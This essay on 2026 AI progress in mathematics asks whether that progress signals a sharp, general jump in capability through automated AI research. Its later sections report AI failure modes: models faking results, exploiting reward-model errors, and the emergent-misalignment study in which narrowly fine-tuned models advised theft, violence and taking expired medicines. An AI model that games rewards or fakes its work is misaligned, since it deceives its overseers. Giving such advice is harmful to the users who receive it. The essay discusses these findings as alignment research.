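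On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

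Then on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean code. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On November 24, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints. Such an algorithm is efficient, and the number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the question of whether one exists in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

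METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) measures the change by counting solutions to problems on standing lists, such as Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize list. By mid-August, AI had helped solve three of them in 2026, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence by the same measure is now much clearer. People solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 26 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute named them in 2000, and then solved two more with AI in under three months.

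### A leap in results or a leap in ability?

Researchers were arguing about sudden leaps well before 2026. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. One of their examples was simple arithmetic. GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters got almost none of the problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at around that size.

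Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the leaps came from how answers were scored. The answer to a sum earned credit only if every digit was right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

The chance of completing a long job is the product of the chances of success at each step. The table shows how this works for a proof of 20 steps and a proof of 200.

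| Success per step | 20-step proof | 200-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | practically 0% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of finishing the short proof from 12% to 82%. The model goes from usually failing the proof to usually completing it, though its accuracy on single steps rises by only nine percentage points. At 0.99 it would still fail the long proof most of the time, so the leap there comes later. That fits the order of events, since models solved contest problems in 2025 and research problems in 2026.

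The steps of a real proof aren't independent, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, and finding the key idea is different from getting one more line of algebra right. The leap is also steeper in mathematics because proofs can be checked. If one attempt at the long proof works 13% of the time, then ten independent attempts contain at least one correct proof about 76% of the time, and Lean can identify it. Ten attempts at a business strategy help much less, because nobody can tell which one is right. So even if models improved equally in both domains, we should expect the results in mathematics to arrive more suddenly.

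Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore means that a burst of solved problems isn't enough to show a burst of ability. The burst of solved problems can still matter, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with one broken step is not a proof, and an AI that can almost break into a bank is very different from one that can. We also can't use the argument to work out how fast the underlying ability rose during 2026, because the dispute was about how scores change with a model's size, not from month to month.

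### Did progress itself speed up?

AI progress in mathematics sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Scores jumped when reasoning models appeared and then rose two to three times as fast as before. Epoch AI's general index and METR's time horizons followed the same pattern. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

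Since then the general index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend predicts about 165 for September 2026, the month when AI solved its first Millennium problem. The best public model that month, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166.

Scores on hard mathematics rose faster in the summer of 2026 than in the year before. The best model scored 6.25% when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in mid-2025, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0% in July 2026 and Astra 97.6% in September. The odds of a right answer rose about 73-fold in the first year and another eightfold in the next two months, roughly three times the monthly growth rate. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in between and the last few points depend on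 a handful of problems.

Forecasters who had the earlier scores still failed to predict the result. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 57% chance that the year's best Tier 4 score would be between 60% and 80%, and only about a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as a "step change." The model began training on August 28 and resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

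Some of the burst came from people trying harder. After the unit distance result, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argued that an existing model could find the disproof, and that a claim of new ability needs a control in which the older model gets the same problems and the same amount of search. OpenAI began its attempt on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumor that somebody else had solved two of them. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a rival team using AI both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out.

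Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, adds that the labs kept solving the same problems. An OpenAI model replicated the Jacobian counterexample after Alpöge posted it, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results. Several models seem to have become able to solve many open problems at about the same time, since a lab would not have caught up so quickly if its rival had stumbled on a secret. Progress probably did speed up in late summer, but it was already fast.

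### What rose with mathematics?

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out about two months apart, so comparing their scores shows what else improved over the same summer. The scores are percentages published by OpenAI.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | 7.8 | 99.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| SRE-Bench (reverse-engineering software) | 55.9 | 88.0 |
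| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 |

As well as improving in mathematics, Astra raised its score for reading sheet music from 0.19 to 0.84. These gains are broader than one would expect if OpenAI fixed one weakness at a time, although it could have trained for all of them at once, and it changed two settings for Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3. Scores in biology, chemistry and medicine barely rose, though they had plenty of room to. How easily answers can be checked doesn't explain the whole pattern, because software engineering scores barely rose either. Despite its record in mathematics, Astra ranked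 behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software, by 164 to 167 on the index in Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

Theoretical computer science advanced along with mathematics. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. But theoretical computer scientists also work by proving theorems, so mathematical ability did not have to generalize far to reach their field.

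Cryptography is a little further away, since it also deals with systems that people use. One of OpenAI's ten August results concerned the closest vector problem, the task of finding the point of a high-dimensional grid nearest to a given point. The problem is related to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and OpenAI's model proved that even rough approximations are hard to find. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced cryptographic weaknesses that Claude found using $100,000 of tokens (Willison, 2026). An attack on a cipher, like a proof, is easy to test once found.

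The results in physics are mixed. An essay in Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. No physicist has one either, so the failure is weak evidence about the gap between AI and people. The essay argues more convincingly that several theories can be consistent and only an experiment can decide between them. It proposes a scale from deductive fields to inductive ones, with AI less successful toward the inductive end.

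Materials science is well toward the inductive end. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 330 multiple-choice problems written from current academic and industrial research. Each problem describes a real study, and the model must choose what the experimenters found or what their evidence supports. Many problems have more than one right option. A model gets full credit for choosing exactly the right options, half credit for choosing only some of them, and no credit if it chooses any wrong option.

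Astra came first among the general-purpose models with 53.7%, and 129 problems went unsolved by all of them. On problems with several answers, 83% of the models' wrong responses included an outcome that the study had not reported. The models tended to choose what sounded plausible. Even a small open model scored about 95% on an older test drawn from a graduate entrance exam, so the difficulty lies in predicting new results rather than in textbook knowledge.

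This is far below 97.6%, but the two figures measure different things. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a description of a composite and a test rig may omit details that even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. Chen and colleagues' next experiment is more informative. They trained a small open model on materials science, and its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, level with Astra, with no drop in its scores on general tests. They designed the training with this benchmark in mind, which may have inflated the result. Still, specialized training allowed a model with a tiny fraction of Astra's mathematical ability to match it, so whatever Astra had learned from mathematics gave it little advantage here.

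There is no comparable measure for writing, and the little evidence points the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on simulated office projects lasting several weeks. Astra's analysis was much better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse, and Sol still had the highest score of all models for presentation.

### One more benchmark

Three years before these results, Patel asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win olympiad gold would be a general intelligence, able to do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that the gold would be just another benchmark, with no moment of revelation. Patel called that answer wise and correct in their 2026 conversation. Models had won gold and improved at many things, but they still failed at others.

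Sanderson's reason is that students can train for many olympiad problems, even though the problems seem to demand pure creativity. He also calls the unevenness fractal, because it reappears within mathematics on closer inspection. Litt had made a similar forecast in January 2026, telling Epoch AI that mathematical ability could stay jagged for a long time.

Sanderson then asked what we could learn from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof might connect two existing fields. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Dyson recognized it from the study of atomic nuclei. A model expert in both subjects could spot such a link on its own. Sanderson thinks this skill has little to do with office work such as video editing.

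The other possibility was that a proof would need a "new mountain," a body of concepts that nobody had developed yet. Fermat's Last Theorem needed two, the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms, before anyone could ask how they were related. Developing new concepts is a different skill from solving a stated problem, and several mathematicians quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* expected AI to be bad at it.

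The unit distance disproof is clearly a bridge. The Riemann proof is harder to classify. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond Alpöge's own command of the subject. One of Claude's suggestions was to use an existing technique, a chain of theta lifts, with a particular length. That sounds like known methods taken very far. But the Fields medalist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, so it is too early to say what is new in it.

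New concepts are also harder to train for, because they can't be checked quickly. Patel's *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system put the Sun in the middle and at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. Training that rewarded accuracy would have rejected his model. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, doubts that this difficulty will protect mathematicians for long. He told Understanding AI that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research.

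### Mathematics as a preview

Patel draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He thinks mathematics is simply ahead of other fields and gives a concrete example of what will happen in them, including in AI research. OpenAI argued similarly in May that a model that can hold a long argument together and connect distant ideas should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine.

Litt's post of July 2025 gives this view some support. He listed the obstacles he thought kept AI from doing good mathematical research on its own: long contexts, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He pointed out that the same obstacles keep it from doing many other jobs. Models have since overcome them in mathematics, and some of the improvement is clearly general. On a test of recall from texts of half a million to a million tokens, Sol scored 73.8% and Astra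 96.3%, a gain that helps lawyers and biologists as much as mathematicians.

Unclear rewards are the exception, because mathematics had a way around them and most other fields do not. Mathematics is therefore likely to be an accurate preview for work where someone can build a good checker, and for the parts of other jobs that depend on memory, planning and consistency. It is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve in fields where answers come from laboratory experiments or take years to become clear.

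### How much of a left turn was it?

The episode resembles the predicted turn most in its speed. AI went from the first prominent open problem it solved on its own to the Riemann hypothesis in six months, and informed people were surprised at nearly every stage. But the olympiad, the unit distance disproof and the August results were all public, and each was a fair sign of what came next. There was less warning time inside OpenAI, where a model went from the start of training to solving a Millennium problem in about a week.

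The leap in mathematics resembles the sharp left turn much less in breadth. The largest gains were in mathematics, closely related fields, and a few scattered tasks, while biology and medicine hardly changed. Mathematics was also a main target of training, so the leap doesn't meet Krakovna and colleagues' condition that a system do well in domains its training did not aim at. Soares can fairly reply that nobody trained a model on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since none existed. The models did generalize far beyond their examples, but within a subject they had been trained on.

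We can learn almost nothing about alignment from the progress in mathematics. Lean accepts any valid proof, whatever the aims of the system that wrote it, so a model could prove very hard theorems without giving any sign of what it would do with a goal of its own.

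## Could AI that is strong at AI research remove its own weaknesses?

GPT-6 Astra is outstanding at mathematics and mediocre at many other things. Its weaknesses might matter little if it were also strong at AI research. An AI that can do AI research but can't edit videos could work out how to train a successor that can, and then do the same for biology, robotics and its other weak areas. On this view, an AI that is strong at AI research would have uneven abilities only temporarily.

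### Patel's argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

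Models became superhuman at well-defined mathematics once they could practice on thousands of problems whose answers a program could check. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can measure whether a new training method worked. For the first stage of training, the usual measure is how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on, which a computer can calculate without human help.

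The way models do mathematics may suit AI research better than it suits mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept such as the Cartesian grid matters more to them than one more settled conjecture. An AI lab mostly wants recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody knows why they work. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already knew that its main ingredient was useful. A persistent AI that had read everything might have put the pieces together sooner. But the researchers of 2015 also had many other promising ingredients that led nowhere, so the transformer probably looks easier to find in hindsight than it was.

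Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimate that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because current models already work about ten times as fast and need no nights or weekends off. (A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week, so these figures give a little over 40.) Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than labs have now. An environment is a simulated task with a way of scoring the result, such as a mock accounting system with books to balance.

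None of this would make models good at other things unless progress in AI research spread. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that it does, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful in many fields. Patel grants that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But it does practically everything much better than GPT-3 did. He imagines automated researchers making as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between those two models.

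He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in chemistry or law, so automated ones presumably could as well. However, the study covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the specialized practice that comes afterward, on which labs now spend heavily.

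### How good is AI at AI research?

AI research involves many kinds of work, and current models are as uneven at these as at everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Two figures in the breakdown by kind of work below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

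| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Building environments is the job that Patel needs automated engineers to do on an enormous scale, and it ranks near the bottom, though it may not stay there. The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds for building environments grow at the same rate, the success rate will rise from 29% to about 54% by May 2027 and 77% by the end of that year. An environment that runs may still train the wrong behavior, so a high completion rate wouldn't guarantee good training. Some of the past gain may also be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over, a caveat from OpenAI reported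 in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Agents contribute least to deciding what to try. In OpenAI's September figures, agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The researchers who handled the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every core idea they named. Two months later, with GPT-6.2 Astra, this had begun to change. One researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Staff complained that agents lack "research taste," a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, but one had no confidence that people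 would keep this advantage for long.

The agents are still useful. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 1.35 times for 26%. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90% of the work. The calculation leaves out that AI can also speed up the work people still lead.

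Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure the total effect by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees from August 12 to October 29. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI multiplied its rate of progress by about 1.7. Employees told METR that AI was mainly helping people rather than contributing on its own.

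Employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. A programmer who writes the code for an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for computers to run it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by exactly how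 much. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, relays complaints about the lack of rigor and the suggestion that Anthropic's progress comes from even faster growth in spending on computing power.

OpenAI's data shows a much smaller change. On its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for public models since late 2024. The two companies used different indexes and starting dates, so both results can be right. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

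The index behind METR's figure also favors tasks that are easy to check. Progress on it could double without the models' weakest abilities improving any faster. METR's finding is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it gives little evidence about whether the added progress makes models less uneven.

### Two results on safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deceiving or flattering users. People had already defined each failure and found a way to measure it. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

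Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment instead. In their test, *TASTE*, a model reads pairs of proposals for safety research and picks the better one in each. On 92 pairs, the best model's choices matched the experts' 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Of three newer models tested in November, two scored near chance, and Sarah Wang (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

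With only 92 pairs, the apparent decline may be luck. A score of 60% is about 55 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about one time in 25. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by luck. Models had made great progress in mathematics by November, but these results show no sign that this had improved their judgment of research proposals. The test treats expert opinion as correct, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. But someone would have to carry out the proposals to show that models consistently judged them better than the experts did.

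To remove its own weaknesses, an AI must be able to choose and measure what to fix, as well as find training that fixes it. Given a measure of bad bookkeeping, agents like Chen's could probably find training that improves the score. But someone still has to notice that the bookkeeping is bad, decide that it matters more than many other faults, and build a measure that a model can't score well on while still doing the job badly.

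Good judgment about which ideas to test matters less when testing all of them is cheap. Instead of choosing between two proposals, an automated lab could try both on small models at little cost. But a full-scale training run is far more expensive, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. How far AI research can go without good judgment therefore depends a good deal on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

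### Would the gains reach what nobody measures?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, predicts that this would happen to an AI improving itself inside a datacenter. Its scores would keep rising, but most of the gains would not carry over to the outside world.

Reed starts from the claim that models get good at whatever they practice. One company that builds training environments says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Models have nothing comparable to practice on for most jobs. The internet has a huge amount of finished code, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. But most of what the internet has about running a company or negotiating with a militia is commentary, and Reed compares learning from this to training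 AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed argues that no method can learn from data that doesn't exist, in response to the usual reply that better methods will let models learn from much less data. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate. Some of the information exists only once people have acted. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed concludes that models will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which takes time and is visible to everyone.

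Scores can mislead even in programming, the field where checking is easiest. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real programs. Scores will probably mislead more in fields such as management, where work is harder to check.

Patel replies that labs can measure general ability, not just skill at particular jobs. He suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or testing whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A learning method that did well on many such tests would be hard to dismiss as a trick, and it would help with jobs that no test covered.

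The evidence so far only partly supports this reply. ARC-AGI-3 is close to Patel's video-game test, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on it than its predecessor did but barely improved in medicine. Either the test measures something narrower than the ability to learn, or a model with that ability still needs medical practice to learn from. Patel's other tests may be better, and several together would be harder to game than one. But a lab that had relied on ARC-AGI-3 would have badly overestimated how general its model had become.

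In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also think the pace at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. Patel can accept this gap in performance, since he counts AI research as checkable and expects its results to help with open-ended tasks. OpenAI's figures and TASTE suggest that the gap also exists within AI research, where AI is better at monitoring a training run than at choosing what to train.

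### Is research strategy the bottleneck?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI governance, thinks that forecasters too often treat AI research as programming, or as hill climbing, which means making many small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Researchers also decide which experiments are worth running, spot conceptual problems and invent new kinds of architecture. A few very general ideas, such as building minds from networks of simple units, started new lines of work, and Ord sees no sign that AI can produce ideas like these. In a passage that Patel quotes, Ord made a similar point about AI models in mathematics, where he sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions."

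But Patel argues that if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, that ability is less necessary than people thought. It should be even less necessary in AI research, because deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't speed up research without strategic insight, since AI already does. It is weaker against Ord's claim about what limits progress. People posed the Millennium problems, so the AI did not have to find a good question. At OpenAI, people also supplied nearly all the core ideas behind the latest models. Hill climbing would be enough if improving today's approach far enough leads to AI that learns any job. If it doesn't, somebody has to think of a different approach, and neither the OpenAI figures nor METR's show AI doing that.

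Ord also doubts that a superintelligence would be ready for every job from the start. It would be like an exceptionally bright graduate who has more raw ability than anyone else but has never run a law firm through a recession. Copies can pool what they learn, but however many there are, they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. Ord thinks reaching senior-level skill could take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

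### How long would the feedback last?

Even if AI took over all of AI research, progress would explode only if AI got better at finding ideas faster than the ideas got harder to find. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one will take 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the one after that 6.75. The intervals keep shrinking, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the intervals grow to 18 months and then 27, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

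The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarizes, conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but said it had no confidence in this conclusion. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge it.

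Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback would get very far with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. In a debate hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone would produce such an explosion within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

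Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then "melt away" fairly quickly.

The project's forecasters distinguish AI that outdoes people only at AI research from AI that can do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports that, after METR's assessment, they all expected the first kind in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of the second before 2028. They allow for a period in which AI is superhuman at AI research but still worse than people at other office jobs, though they expect it to be short. Their forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate of a twofold speedup, which has a range of 1.3 to 3.

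### A broad turn or a long series of repairs?

Suppose that Patel is right about the pace and that automated engineers build environments for every office job. Models would then become good at accounting and contract law by practicing each of them. This would not be generalization in Krakovna and colleagues' sense, because training would have targeted each job, though an employer might not care how the models learned. Models would improve first at jobs that are easy to simulate and score, and later at those that depend on customers, experiments or physical practice. In September 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged, in Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale*, that the models of the time would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own. OpenAI's figure of 29% suggests that this is still hard. Greenblatt expected any speedup from AI building its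 own environments to come gradually, and saw no particular reason to expect a critical threshold.

Broad ability would arrive much more suddenly if automated researchers found a method that let a model learn an unfamiliar job from a modest amount of experience, as a capable person does. That improvement would help in every field where the model could get the experience. This is the strongest case for a sharp turn by way of AI research, and it depends on a discovery that nobody has made. Reed doubts that researchers in a datacenter could recognize the right method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Patel's proposed tests are meant to supply that range, so the disagreement is partly about how much of it a lab can reproduce.

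Patel's route would be fast by ordinary standards either way. If six years of progress took place in one, people would have two months to notice and respond to a problem where they previously had a year. But there would probably be some warning, since the companies already publish figures on the share of research that AI does on its own, and that share is rising.

Soares's main argument concerns a system whose skill at thinking already applies almost everywhere, and it doesn't depend on self-improvement. Patel describes a series of models, each of which a company trains and can test before using it to build the next. Soares's argument requires a general core of intelligence that training can reach, while Patel's requires only that AI research be among the strengths of uneven models and that its results be useful elsewhere. The weak transfer from mathematics to law and medicine therefore counts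 against Soares's route much more than against Patel's.

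## Does good behavior generalize as unevenly as skill?

A sudden gain in ability would be much less dangerous if good behavior spread to new situations as readily as skill does. Soares and Yudkowsky expect skill to spread further, because reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. A model facing something unlike its training can fail in two ways. It may lack the ability to do the job, as GPT-6 Astra did when it couldn't insert a plug, or it may have the ability but do something its developers didn't want, such as faking the result. Part 3 of the claim implies that as models improve, failures of ability in new situations will become rare but failures of alignment will not.

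### The argument that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the opposite view. It starts from an offhand conjecture, in a paper on training with human preferences, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Developers often make a reward model by adding a small component to a language model. This works without much effort, which suggests the language model has already learned most of what a reward model needs. People write about their values constantly, so a model picks them up while learning to predict text. Young children, too, know what they want in new situations long before they can get it.

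Caution also helps more with values than with skill. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can usually do fine by treating it as bad, but being careful won't enable it to repair a machine it doesn't understand. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he firmly opposes even though he has no idea how to make one.

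Judging isn't always the easier task, though. Models that prove famous theorems did no better than chance at picking the stronger of two research proposals. Millidge also concedes that a model trained hard against a reward model may find the reward model's errors, especially if the reward model is much weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models with rubrics. The bigger problem with the argument is that a model can know what people want without acting on it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that AIs will understand their supervisors. It argues that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values.

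Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by replacing evolution with a fictional demigod named Ev. Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago to leave as many descendants as they can, checks that the design works in the Africa of the time, and leaves. Humans then invent options that Ev never tested the design against, such as ice cream and video games. Ev might still be fairly satisfied, since people still have children, and some writers conclude from this that evolution's alignment of humans has held up rather well.

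AI developers can check on their creations much more often than Ev did. If people take part in each step of an AI's work, they can give feedback on each new option as it arises, and Millidge's argument applies. But if the AI keeps making discoveries by itself, its training becomes a steadily worse guide to the choices it faces. Byrnes expects people to eventually build AIs that work this way, and he leans pessimistic. In his view, how far alignment generalizes depends on how closely people supervise an AI as well as on how they trained it.

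### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can test how behavior spreads by *fine-tuning* a finished model, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, its tips for making money all involved theft or violence, and it named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. In a follow-up, some of them trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

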